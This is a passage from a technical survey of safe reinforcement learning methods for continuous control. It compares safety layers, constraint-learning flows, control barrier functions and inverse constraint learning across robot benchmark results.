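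The density estimate is the weak point of this method. The results depend heavily on how widely it smooths each sample, and Theile and colleagues expect difficulties with many action components. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) later trained SAC and PPO on top of such a network. They store latent actions instead of environment actions, as CV-Flows does. They aim for faster learning with feasibility models that may be imperfect, and say they don't aim to guarantee constraint satisfaction.

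### Flows built from known constraints

If the constraints are simple, a designer can write the flow by hand instead of training it. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024) give each constraint its own invertible function that squashes the whole action space into the set that the constraint allows. They have such functions for boxes, spheres and ellipsoids, and assume that every allowed set is convex. Applying the functions one after another gives a normalizing flow with an exact density, so SAC can compute its entropy bonus without approximation. A designer can also plot the actions after each function to see how that constraint changed them.

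The order of the functions matters because the last one guarantees its own constraint but may move an action out of a set that an earlier function had put it in. For example, suppose one constraint requires a torque between 0.4 and 1, and a more important one requires a torque between −0.5 and 0.5. If the last function is a ↦ 0.5·tanh(2a), it maps 0.45, which satisfies both constraints, to 0.36, which breaks the first. Rietz and colleagues apply the most important constraint last, so the agent satisfies the more important one when two constraints conflict. But the agent may break the less important one even when the two don't conflict, so this construction guarantees less than projection onto the intersection of the two sets.

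The experiment was small. The agent, a point in a plane, had to reach a series of goals without hitting walls or a central obstacle, and without letting its battery fall below 20%. The battery lost 1% per step, and each episode lasted 100 steps. Near an obstacle, the box of allowed movements shrank. As the battery ran down, the circle of allowed movements also shrank, and its centre moved to the nearest charging station. The battery rule therefore does more than enforce the 20% limit, because it also guides the agent to a charging station.

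Over three random seeds, this agent learned as fast as an unconstrained one and kept to the constraints almost perfectly from the start. An agent penalised 100 for each violation became overcautious and earned much lower returns. A Lagrangian agent came close to the best return only at the end of training, after many early violations. Part of the advantage came from the designers' knowledge of where the obstacles and charging stations were, which the penalised agents had to discover. Rietz and colleagues did not compare their flow with projection, which could have used the same knowledge.

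## Learning the signal when the constraint is unknown

Projection, penalties and flows all need a formula or a test for the feasible set C(s). But a datacentre operator may know only that the temperature has to stay below a limit, not which fan and pump settings will keep it there. Sometimes a designer has only a record of careful operators running the system. In both cases, the designer has to learn the violation signal from data, and errors in the signal carry over to every method that uses it.

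### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, start from readings that must stay below a limit, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall. The agent can observe the reading c(s) in the current state, but to choose an action it needs the reading in the next state, s′. They approximate it as

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s)ᵀa

A small neural network computes the vector w(s) from the state. Each entry estimates how much the reading rises per unit of one action component. Each limit has its own network.

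The agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task to generate training data. The network was then fitted to the recorded transitions (s, a, s′) by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed c(s′). Ten hidden neurons were enough. The fit doesn't depend on the policy that produced the data, so logs from a plant's normal operation could also be used.

If the reading may not exceed c_max, the model turns this state-wise constraint into a linear limit on the action:

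w(s)ᵀa ≤ c_max − c(s)

For a single linear limit, closest-point projection has a closed form:

λ = max( (w(s)ᵀa + c(s) − c_max) / (w(s)ᵀw(s)), 0 ), and the executed action is a − λw(s)

The numerator is the predicted violation. This safety layer takes a few lines of code and no solver, whereas OptLayer needed a solver and hand-written limits. The safety layer is still a closest-point projection, so an actor trained through it loses the part of its gradient along w(s).

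With several limits, Dalal and colleagues compute a λ for each and correct only for the largest. They assume that at most one limit is active at the solution, which they consider reasonable for an agent among obstacles because only one obstacle is nearest at a time. This assumption can fail at a corner, where two limits are active at once. If two torques are each limited to 0.2 and the agent proposes (0.6, 0.5), the values of λ are 0.4 and 0.3. The formula therefore corrects only the first torque, and the executed action (0.2, 0.5) still exceeds the second limit.

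The formula can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose a single torque has to satisfy a ≤ 0.2 and 0.1a ≤ 0.03, which is equivalent to a ≤ 0.3. For a proposal of 0.6, the nearest allowed torque is 0.2, where only the first limit is active. The values of λ are 0.4 and 3, so the formula corrects for the second limit and returns 0.3. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it evaluates the other limits at the corrected action, while the formula evaluates them at the proposed one. Using a quadratic-program solver avoids both problems. Dalal and colleagues also suggest merging limits, for example by predicting the distance to the nearer of two walls. This worked about as well as separate limits in a rudimentary test on their simplest task.

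*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe driving agents, has only one cost signal, so it can use the closed form without this assumption. It keeps training the linear model alongside the policy, because an improving policy reaches states that the original data may not cover. Dalal and colleagues saw no benefit from continued training on their own tasks.

### A ball and a wrong coefficient

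Suppose a ball at position 0.9 must stay below 1.0, and an action a moves it by 0.1a, so every action up to 1 is safe. If the network has learned a coefficient of 0.08 instead of 0.1, the learned limit is 0.9 + 0.08a ≤ 1.0, which allows actions up to 1.25. For a proposed action of 2, λ is 0.06/0.0064, or about 9.4, and the layer returns 1.25. This action moves the ball to 1.025, which violates the constraint.

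The projection was computed correctly here, and the learned violation magnitude of the executed action is zero. Projecting again wouldn't help, because it would use the same wrong coefficient. An error in the other direction reduces return instead of safety. With a learned coefficient of 0.12, the layer allows actions up to 0.83, and the ball stops at 0.983.

The usual protection is a margin. In their ball tasks, Dalal and colleagues set the safety layer's limit at 0.9, although the real boundary was at 1.0. With this margin and a coefficient of 0.08, the ball could pass 1.0 only if a single action could move it by more than 0.5. The margin had little effect on the task, since the targets the ball had to reach never lay beyond 0.8.

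They tested the layer with DDPG on four simulated tasks. In Ball1D and Ball3D, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a jumping target. In Space-Corridor and Space-Arena, it controls the thrust of a spaceship that must reach a target without touching the walls. The spaceship's margin was 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. The safety layer prevented every violation on all four tasks, in all ten random seeds. DDPG with a penalty near the boundaries violated the constraints in a significant share of episodes at all six penalty margins they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target. Without the layer, collisions kept ending episodes before the agent could find the reward.

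The count of zero violations comes from evaluation episodes run throughout training. It excludes the random episodes used to fit the model, which ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary. For real plants, Dalal and colleagues assume that a cautious backup controller takes over at that point.

### CV-Flows with a learned signal

Brahmanage and colleagues use the same linear model to train a flow. They write each limit so that c_i(s) ≤ 0 is safe, fit w_i to transitions from a random policy, and define

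CV(a, s) = Σ_i max(c_i(s) + w_i(s)ᵀa, 0)

This learned CV replaces the exact one in the flow's training loss. SAC then acts through the flow as before, except that the final projection uses the learned limits.

They ran this on Dalal and colleagues' four tasks. The table gives the execution violation rate as a percentage of training episodes, with standard deviations over ten seeds. All the methods project onto learned limits. SPre+ is the SAC version of DPre+, the penalised projection method.

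| Method | Ball1D | Ball3D | Space-Corridor | Space-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Flows with SAC | 0 | 0.37 ± 0.68 | 12.06 ± 6.30 | 10.78 ± 4.07 |
| CV-Flows with DDPG | 0 | 2.67 ± 5.87 | 39.08 ± 27.76 | 21.90 ± 14.98 |
| SPre+ | 0 | 23.16 ± 17.72 | 23.71 ± 26.31 | 13.60 ± 6.01 |
| DPre+ | 0 | 16.01 ± 11.82 | 54.32 ± 31.63 | 51.65 ± 29.59 |
| FlowPG | 0 | 4.07 ± 4.16 | 59.07 ± 38.09 | 29.32 ± 17.41 |
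| NFWPO | 0 | 0 | 89.54 ± 2.48 | 91.74 ± 1.95 |

CV-Flows with SAC had the lowest violation rate on both spaceship tasks, but its lead over SPre+ was within the variation between seeds. In the corridor, switching the learning algorithm from SAC to DDPG more than tripled CV-Flows' violations.

The final returns of CV-Flows with SAC were 60.6 on Ball1D, 41.9 on Ball3D, and 1,000 on each spaceship task. Brahmanage and colleagues report that it beat the baselines on every task except Ball1D, where the returns were comparable. NFWPO had no violations on Ball3D, but its return there was much lower. The spaceship earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, and its return did not vary between seeds, so the trained agents reached the target every time in the final evaluation. Most of their collisions therefore probably happened earlier in training. With DDPG, the return in the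 corridor was 900 with a standard deviation of 316, which would result from nine seeds always reaching the target and one never reaching it.

### Why violations survive projection

One reason agents still broke limits after projection is error in the learned coefficients, as the ball example shows. Another, shown by the spaceship tasks, is that the linear model has no term for movement that the current action doesn't cause. If a = 0, the model predicts that the reading stays the same. This suits the ball, whose velocity is the action, but a spaceship keeps drifting when its engines are off.

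Suppose the ship is at 0.97 and moving at 0.04 per step towards the wall at 1.0. The thrust a lies between −1 and 1 and changes the velocity by 0.01a. The next position is 1.01 + 0.01a, so only full reverse thrust keeps the ship from passing 1.0. The linear model predicts 0.97 + 0.01a, so it marks every thrust as safe. A second learned term that depends only on the state would remove this error.

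A margin partly compensates for the missing term. With the limit set at 0.95, the layer outputs reverse thrust as soon as the ship passes that point, which is early enough if the ship is slow. Brahmanage and colleagues describe no such margin. DPre+ also projects DDPG's actions onto learned linear limits, and the lack of a margin may be why it had violations in over half of its spaceship episodes when Dalal and colleagues had none. The two papers also count different episodes, one during training and the other during evaluation.

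Drift may also explain an odd finding by Dalal and colleagues. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each data-collection episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Under constant thrust, a ship soon drifts in that direction, so the network can attribute the drift to the current action. This makes its predictions more accurate for such episodes, but also makes it wrongly predict that reversing the thrust would reverse the movement at once. A low prediction error on the collected data is therefore poor evidence that the learned limits are right for other actions.

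### Safe for one step only

An agent with perfect one-step predictions can still enter a state with no safe action. Suppose the ship is at 0.90 and moving at 0.06 per step. Its next position is at most 0.97, so every thrust passes the one-step test. But even with full braking from the start, its next positions are 0.95, 0.99 and 1.02. At 0.99, no thrust can keep it off the wall, so C(s) is empty and projection has no solution. If its initial speed had been 0.05, full braking would have stopped it exactly at 1.0.

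*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) gives a similar example, in which a safe first action leads to a state where no second action is safe. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and restrict their claims to physical systems in which changing one or a few actions is enough to avoid a violation, given a reasonable margin.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) finds dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there can lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. In the example, this rule first marks position 0.99 with speed 0.04, then position 0.95 with speed 0.05, then position 0.90 with speed 0.06. A policy that is guaranteed to stay safe exists only if the agent starts in an unmarked state.

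*FAITH* (2026), a method for systems with unknown dynamics, uses a graded version of this test. Its harm function is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation. The safety value of a state is the lowest peak harm that any policy can achieve from there. If harm is the distance past the wall, a ship at position 0.90 with a speed of 0.06 has a safety value of 0.05, because it comes to rest at 1.05 under full braking. At a speed of 0.05, the safety value is zero. This violation signal covers the whole future, so the agent can detect a coming violation several steps earlier than it could with a one-step prediction.

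### Invariant sets and control barrier functions

A control-invariant set is a set of states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it in the set. If the agent starts inside the set and C(s) contains only the actions that keep it there, C(s) never becomes empty. For the ship, the set contains the states in which it has enough room left to stop. Markgraf and colleagues use safe sets of this kind that also allow for disturbances.

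A control barrier function describes such a set with a single number B(s), which is zero or positive for states in the set and negative outside. It must always be possible to choose an action that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall quickly while it is large but has to stop falling when it reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents this condition as equivalent to the invariance of the set.

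If an agent at position x sets its velocity u directly and the wall is at 1, it can use B = 1 − x. With α(B) = 2B, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x). The agent may approach the wall at a speed of up to 0.2 when it is at 0.9, but only up to 0.02 when it is at 0.99. OptLayer's limit on how fast the arm may approach an obstacle has the same form.

With thrust instead of velocity, this B no longer works, because its rate of change is −v whatever the thrust. B also has to include the braking distance:

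B = 1 − x − v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed towards the wall and b is the strongest possible deceleration. At B = 0, the condition requires full braking.

In many physical systems, the rate of change of the state is linear in the action, so the barrier condition is a linear limit on the action. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes the standard filter, a quadratic program that finds the nearest action satisfying this condition. The filter is again a closest-point projection, but the set it projects onto accounts for future states.

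The guarantee requires much more knowledge than the safety layer does. The designer of the ship's barrier has to know b. If the true value is 1 and the designer assumes 1.25, a ship approaching at 0.4 starts to brake when it has 0.064 of space left, although it needs 0.08. Yang and Sibai explain that, for more complicated systems, the methods that guarantee a correct barrier require both the dynamics and the set of failure states, and the computation they need grows rapidly as state variables are added. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) computed the unsafe states of a simulated car with three state variables on a grid of 200 points per variable, or 8 million points. Six variables would require 64 trillion. Neural networks can represent barrier functions for larger systems, but these lack the guarantee and require examples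 of states labelled safe or unsafe.

### Limits inferred from demonstrations

Some limits are hard to specify even in terms of states. Tailgating, for instance, is hard to define exactly, though most drivers avoid it. Inverse constraint learning infers such limits from the behaviour of an expert who obeys them. The learner usually knows the reward the expert was trying to earn. If some behaviour would have earned more reward but the expert never showed it, the learner infers that it was forbidden.

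Qadri and colleagues use a common method that alternates between two steps. They first train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the constraint. They then train a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the new estimate.

They prove that, under ideal conditions, this procedure recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, known as the backward reachable tube, rather than the smaller set of failure states. An expert who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is inevitable, so the demonstrations can't be used to tell the two sets apart. The proof assumes exact optimisation and an expert whose behaviour is random enough to visit every state outside the tube.

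They checked the result with two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. For the agile car, the learned set nearly matched the obstacle. For the car with weaker speed and steering control, the set was visibly larger and resembled the tube they had computed from the dynamics.

This helps with long-run safety. If the learned set is the tube, a one-step test is enough, because the agent can still avoid failure from any state outside it. But the learned limit then depends on the expert's machine as well as the environment. An agile car that uses the sluggish car's limit will avoid states it could have handled. The agile car's limit may contain little more than the obstacle, so a sluggish car that uses it has to plan ahead instead of relying on a one-step test.

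Yang and Sibai use such a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a neural barrier function on the labels. On four simulated systems, their barriers outperformed two earlier methods that learn from demonstrations and did about as well as barriers trained on true labels. However, the method requires the system's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the task but ignores safety. If the expert departs from that controller for reasons other than safety, the method may label harmless states as unsafe.

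Many inverse methods have to explore, and may break the unknown constraint while doing so. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this with a method called CF-KKT, which uses only safe demonstrations:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the expert's transitions.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random noise to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict where the altered actions would lead.
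3. Keep the altered stretches whose predicted return, including an estimate of later rewards, is higher than the expert's.
4. Train a constraint network to give these stretches positive values, which mean a violation, and the expert's own states values at or just below zero.

Another term in the loss favours constraints under which the expert's actions approximately satisfy the optimality conditions. Step 3 relies on a proof by contradiction. If an altered stretch obeyed the constraint and earned more reward, the expert could have followed it and then continued as well as possible, so the expert's behaviour wouldn't have been optimal. Any altered stretch that earns more reward must therefore break the constraint in at least one step. However, the training loss raises the average value over the whole stretch, so it can also mark harmless steps as violations.

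Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from recorded data but also needs trajectories from policies that may break the constraint. They measured accuracy by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions by the combined area of both. Across four simulated mazes, CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For every method, they used the 15% of grid points with the highest scores as the predicted unsafe region, so the results depend more on whether a method finds the right places than on whether it judges their extent correctly.

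They also trained policies for five simulated robot tasks with the learned constraints. CF-KKT reduced the average number of violating steps by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. On one task with a four-legged robot, violating steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000, while the return fell from 1,257 to 1,130. The method still falls well short of keeping every action within the constraint. On a second task with a four-legged robot, 15.3 steps per 1,000 broke it.

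When the form of the constraint is known, a single demonstration can be enough to estimate its boundary. Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary at −2.98 for a running robot and −2.05 for a four-legged one. The true value for both was −3. The robots had to stay above the boundary, so both estimates were too strict. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 for the four-legged robot, which would let it go almost a full unit too far.

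CF-KKT needs a known, differentiable reward and a dynamics model that stays accurate slightly outside the demonstrations. If the model is wrong there, an altered stretch of trajectory may only seem to earn more reward, and the network learns to forbid something harmless. The network makes the same mistake if the expert overlooked a better option that was allowed.

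## Feasibility, return and running time in comparative tests

By 2023, researchers had proposed many ways to keep an agent's actions feasible, but nobody had compared them broadly. Kasaura and colleagues then tested 13 algorithms, nine based on TD3 and four on SAC, on the same tasks. The papers on two later methods, CV-Flows and ARAM, use several of these algorithms as baselines.

### The 2023 benchmark

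The benchmark has 12 constrained tasks, which combine four simulated robots (the two-joint arm, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) with various limits on torque and power. Every algorithm maps its actions into the feasible set before the robot executes them, so the benchmark compares returns and running times rather than violations. Each result is an average over ten random seeds. After each run, Kasaura and colleagues evaluated the best policy found during training rather than the final one.

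DPro, DPre and DPre+ combine TD3 with closest-point projection in different ways. DPro is the mismatched baseline, whose actor update ignores the projection. DPre treats the projection as part of the environment, so its critic learns from proposed actions. DPre+ adds a penalty to DPre, and SPre+ is the same as DPre+ but uses SAC instead of TD3.

The table gives average returns on six of the tasks, and w_i and θ_i have the same meanings as before. "One limit" means that the sum of max(w_i a_i, 0) is capped at 10. "Two limits" means that the sum of w_i a_i is capped at 10 and the sum of a_i² sin²θ_i at 0.1. HalfCheetah has a single cap of 20 on the sum of w_i a_i.

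| Task | DPro | DPre | DPre+ | NFWPO | α-projection with TD3 | SPre+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, disc | −4.7 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| Hopper, one limit | 3,151 | 3,354 | 3,295 | 3,309 | 3,265 | 3,278 |
| Hopper, two limits | 987 | 3,179 | 3,261 | 1,785 | 3,260 | 2,992 |
| Walker2D, one limit | 1,479 | 4,460 | 4,898 | 4,454 | 4,071 | 4,595 |
| Walker2D, two limits | 856 | 3,959 | 4,102 | 3,408 | 3,377 | 4,127 |
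| HalfCheetah | 6,062 | 8,255 | 8,475 | 6,213 | 9,165 | 9,973 |

DPre is one of the simplest possible methods, yet it beat DPro on all six tasks, often by a factor of three or more. Several earlier papers, including the one on NFWPO, had used DPro as a baseline, which made their own methods look better than they would have next to DPre. The SAC algorithms also did well, with SPre+ or its penalty-free version ranking in the top three on 10 of the 12 constrained tasks.

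Some of the tasks are of little use for evaluating the methods. On the Hopper with one limit, all 11 algorithms tested scored between 3,151 and 3,354. On the arm, TD3 scored 17.6 without the disc constraint and 19.7 with the disc and DPre+. The constraint apparently made the task easier, perhaps because the agent had fewer torques to explore, so we can't use the arm to measure how much return an agent gives up for feasibility.

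Optimisation layers slowed training without clearly improving returns. The software could not express the constraints of four tasks. On three others, training with a layer was too slow at the usual batch sizes of 100 to 256 samples, so Kasaura and colleagues reran all the algorithms with batches of 16. With a penalty added, the layer's returns were 7,306 on HalfCheetah, 3,290 on Hopper and 3,292 on Walker2D, compared with 6,787, 3,247 and 3,767 for DPre+. Standard errors on HalfCheetah and Walker2D were between 246 and 506, so neither method was clearly better. The small batches also sharply reduced some algorithms' returns (SPre+ fell from 9,973 to 7,071 on HalfCheetah), so few people would choose these settings.

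α-projection and radial squashing performed about as well as the layers with TD3 and ran much faster. With SAC, Kasaura and colleagues put the runtime overhead of these two maps at 140% to 150% relative to SPre+.

### A later test with rate limits

A 2026 test with rate limits gave a similar result for projection. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* compares six methods on four robots, each with TD3 and SAC, over five seeds. In all eight combinations of robot and algorithm, a version of the penalised baseline beat the projection method whose critic ignores the projection. On HalfCheetah with TD3, the penalised version had a return of 3,641, compared with 1,484 for projection.

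The paper's own method, DD-SRad, did better still. It squashes the change in each joint's command to fit within that joint's limit, which matches the box shape of rate limits exactly and needs no solver. On Ant, a four-legged robot, its return with TD3 was 4,260, against 2,917 for the penalised baseline. On Hopper, also with TD3, its lead was only 56 points, with standard deviations of 384 and 196.

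The same paper's comparison with radial squashing is less fair because its version squashes all joints together into one ball, whose radius is the tightest joint limit. On Ant, four joints may change by 0.2 per step and the other four by 0.5, so the ball covers about 0.04% of the allowed box. This version had a return of 1,246. Radial squashing as Kasaura and colleagues define it extends to the boundary in every direction, so it would cover the whole box.

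### CV-Flows on eight robot tasks

Brahmanage and colleagues reused the six tasks in the table above and added two with non-convex constraints. These are the ring for the two-joint arm and a shell for the Hopper, which requires the squared torques to sum to between 1.4 and 1.5. About 5% of the Hopper's torque range satisfies this. They trained each method with ten seeds and limited each run to 48 hours, so a slow method could run out of time before finishing its training steps.

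The next table gives the proposal violation rate, which is the percentage of all training steps on which a method proposed an infeasible action. Every method projected infeasible proposals before executing them, so the rate shows how often the solver was called rather than how often an infeasible action was executed.

| Task | CV-Flows with SAC | CV-Flows with DDPG | FlowPG | NFWPO | SPre+ | DPre+ |
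|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, ring | 0.01 | 0.01 | 24.79 | 95.50 | 97.03 | 98.15 |
| Hopper, shell | 2.18 | 7.26 | 32.29 | 74.89 | 77.72 | 74.10 |
| Arm, disc | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 22.71 | 16.47 | 82.51 |
| Hopper, one limit | 0.25 | 3.26 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 3.25 | 3.67 |
| Hopper, two limits | 2.42 | 2.51 | 53.91 | 2.14 | 7.83 | 42.44 |
| Walker2D, one limit | 2.41 | 3.77 | 16.40 | 4.50 | 11.70 | 30.55 |
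| Walker2D, two limits | 1.55 | 1.38 | 47.80 | 3.00 | 20.44 | 84.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.04 | 34.91 | 61.10 | 9.73 | 46.66 | 73.57 |

On the ring, CV-Flows with SAC needed about 100 solver calls per million steps. FlowPG needed about 248,000, and the three projection-based methods needed between 955,000 and 982,000.

The paper's main method, the SAC version of CV-Flows, came second to a baseline on two tasks. On the Hopper with two limits, its rate of 2.42% differed from NFWPO's 2.14% by less than the variation between seeds. After training, the gap was wider, at 4.63% against 2.45%. On the disc, FlowPG's lead was small but consistent across seeds.

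NFWPO uses solvers more than its low rates indicate, because Brahmanage and colleagues count only the calls needed to correct actions. Unlike DPre+ and SPre+, NFWPO also needs a solver in every actor update.

With fewer solver calls, CV-Flows ran much faster than the baselines only on the two non-convex tasks, where it completed roughly ten times as many steps per second as DPre+, SPre+ and NFWPO, and at least twice as many as FlowPG. On the other six tasks, its speed was generally similar to theirs. On Walker2D with two limits, DPre+ made 55 times as many solver calls as CV-Flows, but each call was quick because the problem was convex. The speed measure covers only the reinforcement learning, not the time needed to train the flow beforehand.

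Neither non-convex task has a hand-written map among its baselines. For the ring, a policy could output an angle and a radius between 0.2 and 0.2236, which would make every proposal feasible without a flow or a solver. The ring is therefore a good test of whether a flow can learn a difficult shape, but success on it gives little reason to use a flow.

Brahmanage and colleagues describe CV-Flows' returns as comparable to those of DPre+ and SPre+ on all eight tasks, but they give numbers only for CV-Flows and plot the baselines' returns. In the 2023 benchmark, SPre+ had higher returns than those reported for CV-Flows on five of the six shared tasks, including Walker2D with one limit (4,595 against 3,733). However, the older scores come from the best policy of each run and the newer ones from the end of training, so the comparison doesn't establish that CV-Flows lowers returns.

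### The flow and the learning algorithm

CV-Flows with SAC differs from FlowPG in two ways, one of which is that FlowPG uses DDPG. The DDPG version of CV-Flows helps separate the two effects. Like FlowPG, it trains the critic on environment actions and passes the critic's gradient through the flow.

On HalfCheetah, the proposal violation rate is 61.10% with FlowPG, 34.91% with CV-Flows and DDPG, and 5.04% with CV-Flows and SAC, so more than half of the improvement comes from switching from DDPG to SAC. On the ring, the Hopper with two limits and both Walker2D tasks, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing FlowPG's flow with that of CV-Flows. On the disc, CV-Flows with DDPG had a rate of 0.00%, below FlowPG's 0.03%, so CV-Flows' second place there was due to SAC, not to how it trains its flow.

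Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because FlowPG's flow starts from a uniform distribution and the flow in CV-Flows starts from a Gaussian one. This difference also changes how the actor explores.

DDPG may have done poorly on HalfCheetah because its latent actions were often near the edges of the latent space. It lacks the corrected entropy bonus that keeps SAC's latent actions near the centre, and it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each latent component. With six components, some may often reach the clipping limit of 3. Brahmanage and colleagues did not test this explanation.

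Fewer infeasible proposals didn't bring higher returns. The DDPG version had the higher average return on five of the eight tasks, including both Walker2D tasks (4,263 against 3,733 with one limit, and 3,662 against 3,335 with two). SAC had the higher return on HalfCheetah (9,181 against 8,171). The largest uncertainty is on Hopper with two limits, where SAC averaged 2,594 with a standard deviation of 1,127, so at least one of its runs probably went badly.

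### ARAM's returns, acceptance rates and speed

Hung and colleagues tested ARAM on five robot tasks and three allocation tasks, with five seeds each. In one of the robot tasks, HopperVel, the Hopper must hold a speed of 3 metres per second. In one allocation task, the agent sets the rates of nine packet flows that share eight network links. In the other two, it distributes bikes over three or five stations.

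The table shows the share of feasible actions that each trained policy proposed, before any correction.

| Task | ARAM | NFWPO | FlowPG | SPre+ | DPre+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| HopperVel | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Arm, disc | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
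| Network | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Bikes, three stations | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Bikes, five stations | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

NFWPO proposed feasible actions at least as often as ARAM on five of the eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, the share of ARAM's proposed actions that were feasible also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

The argument for ARAM is based on return and computation. Hung and colleagues report that it learned faster than all four baselines in both environment steps and hours, and that NFWPO and FlowPG had lower returns even though the actions they proposed were feasible. DPre+ and SPre+ did badly on the allocation tasks. Another network task, with 20 flows and 30 links, gave similar results.

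Those comparisons come from learning curves. The only numerical returns compare ARAM with a version of FOCOPS, the method for long-term costs, that has an added projection step. ARAM's return was 3,070 on Hopper, compared with 2,270 for FOCOPS, 8,380 compared with 6,080 on HalfCheetah, and 5,000 compared with 3,060 on Ant. But FOCOPS can't reuse old experience the way SAC does, so part of the gap is probably unrelated to constraints.

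ARAM also made fewer solver calls than the baselines, mostly by two to five orders of magnitude. However, ARAM usually draws again after an infeasible proposal, while the projection methods call a solver. The number of solver calls therefore closely reflects how often DPre+ and SPre+ propose infeasible actions, but not how often ARAM does.

ARAM also chose actions fastest on the four tasks that Hung and colleagues timed. It took 45 seconds to choose a million actions on the arm, where the baselines took 67 to 303 seconds, and 57 seconds on HalfCheetah, where they took 180 to 254. Hung and colleagues attribute this speed to ARAM making almost no solver calls, but the arm results don't fit that explanation well. SPre+ took 303 seconds there even though 93% of its proposals were feasible, while DPre+ took 71 seconds with only 25% feasible.

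These differences in running time hardly matter for a robot in operation. The slowest method needed 0.3 milliseconds per action on average, and the arm that Pham and colleagues trained received a command only every 100 milliseconds. A faster method is more useful in simulation, where training can take millions of steps.

Average running times also don't show occasional long waits. Stolz and colleagues timed sampling from 6,000 random policies restricted to polytopes with two to six action components. Acceptance-rejection was often fast but sometimes took very long. The hit-and-run random walk had less variable times but a higher median. Switching to hit-and-run after 100 failed draws removed the outliers. ARAM's times don't show how long its slowest actions took, which matters when a controller has to act by a deadline.

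### ARAM and CV-Flows have not met

No published test appears to compare ARAM with CV-Flows. Both papers came out in 2025 and use DPre+, SPre+, NFWPO and FlowPG as baselines, but neither includes the other's method. Stolz and colleagues discuss both lines of work but compare only variants of their own method. The paper on DD-SRad lists ARAM and FlowPG in a table of properties but leaves them out of its experiments. The table marks both as unable to handle a feasible set that changes with the previous action, although both accept sets that depend on the state, which can include the previous action.

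The two papers share some constraints, so one can try to compare their results indirectly. On HalfCheetah, the trained CV-Flows policy proposed feasible actions 95% of the time and ARAM's 78%, with returns of 9,181 for CV-Flows and 8,380 for ARAM. On the Hopper with one limit, both policies proposed feasible actions at least 99% of the time, with returns of 2,935 for CV-Flows and 3,070 for ARAM.

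These numbers are weak evidence for comparing ARAM and CV-Flows, because the two papers report different results for the baselines they share. For SPre+ on the Hopper, Hung and colleagues measured 40% feasible proposals and Brahmanage and colleagues 95%. For FlowPG on HalfCheetah, the figures are 78% and 39%. The test conditions for ARAM and CV-Flows may differ just as much. The arm tasks also use different reward scales, with a return of −4.78 for ARAM and 23.55 for CV-Flows.

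Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Hung and colleagues write that they used the 2023 benchmark's settings for DPre+, SPre+ and NFWPO, but they list a learning rate of 0.001 for all three. The benchmark used 0.0003 for SAC on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the same rate as ARAM. SPre+ may therefore have run at more than three times its tuned learning rate. ARAM also builds on Q-Pensieve, which stores earlier versions of the critic and reuses them to learn from less data. The baselines don't use it, so ARAM's faster learning can't be credited to acceptance-rejection and the penalty alone.

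### Requirements, guarantees and costs

The table covers methods for continuous actions. Its guarantees all assume that the formula or test for the feasible set is correct.

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee for executed actions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | a violation signal | none | violations during training; tuning the weight |
| Projection in the environment with a penalty (DPre+, SPre+) | a formula and a solver | feasible if the solver succeeds | a solver call per infeasible proposal; tuning the weight |
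| Optimisation layer | convex constraints that the software can express | feasible if the solver succeeds | a solver and its derivative in every update; lost gradient |
| NFWPO | a closed, bounded convex set and a solver | feasible if the solver succeeds | solver calls for every state in each actor update |
| α-projection, radial squashing | a star-shaped set with a known centre | feasible by construction | finding the centre; little or no gradient along the ray |
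| Soft-radial projection | a convex set with a known interior point | feasible, always strictly inside the set | actions on the boundary are out of reach |
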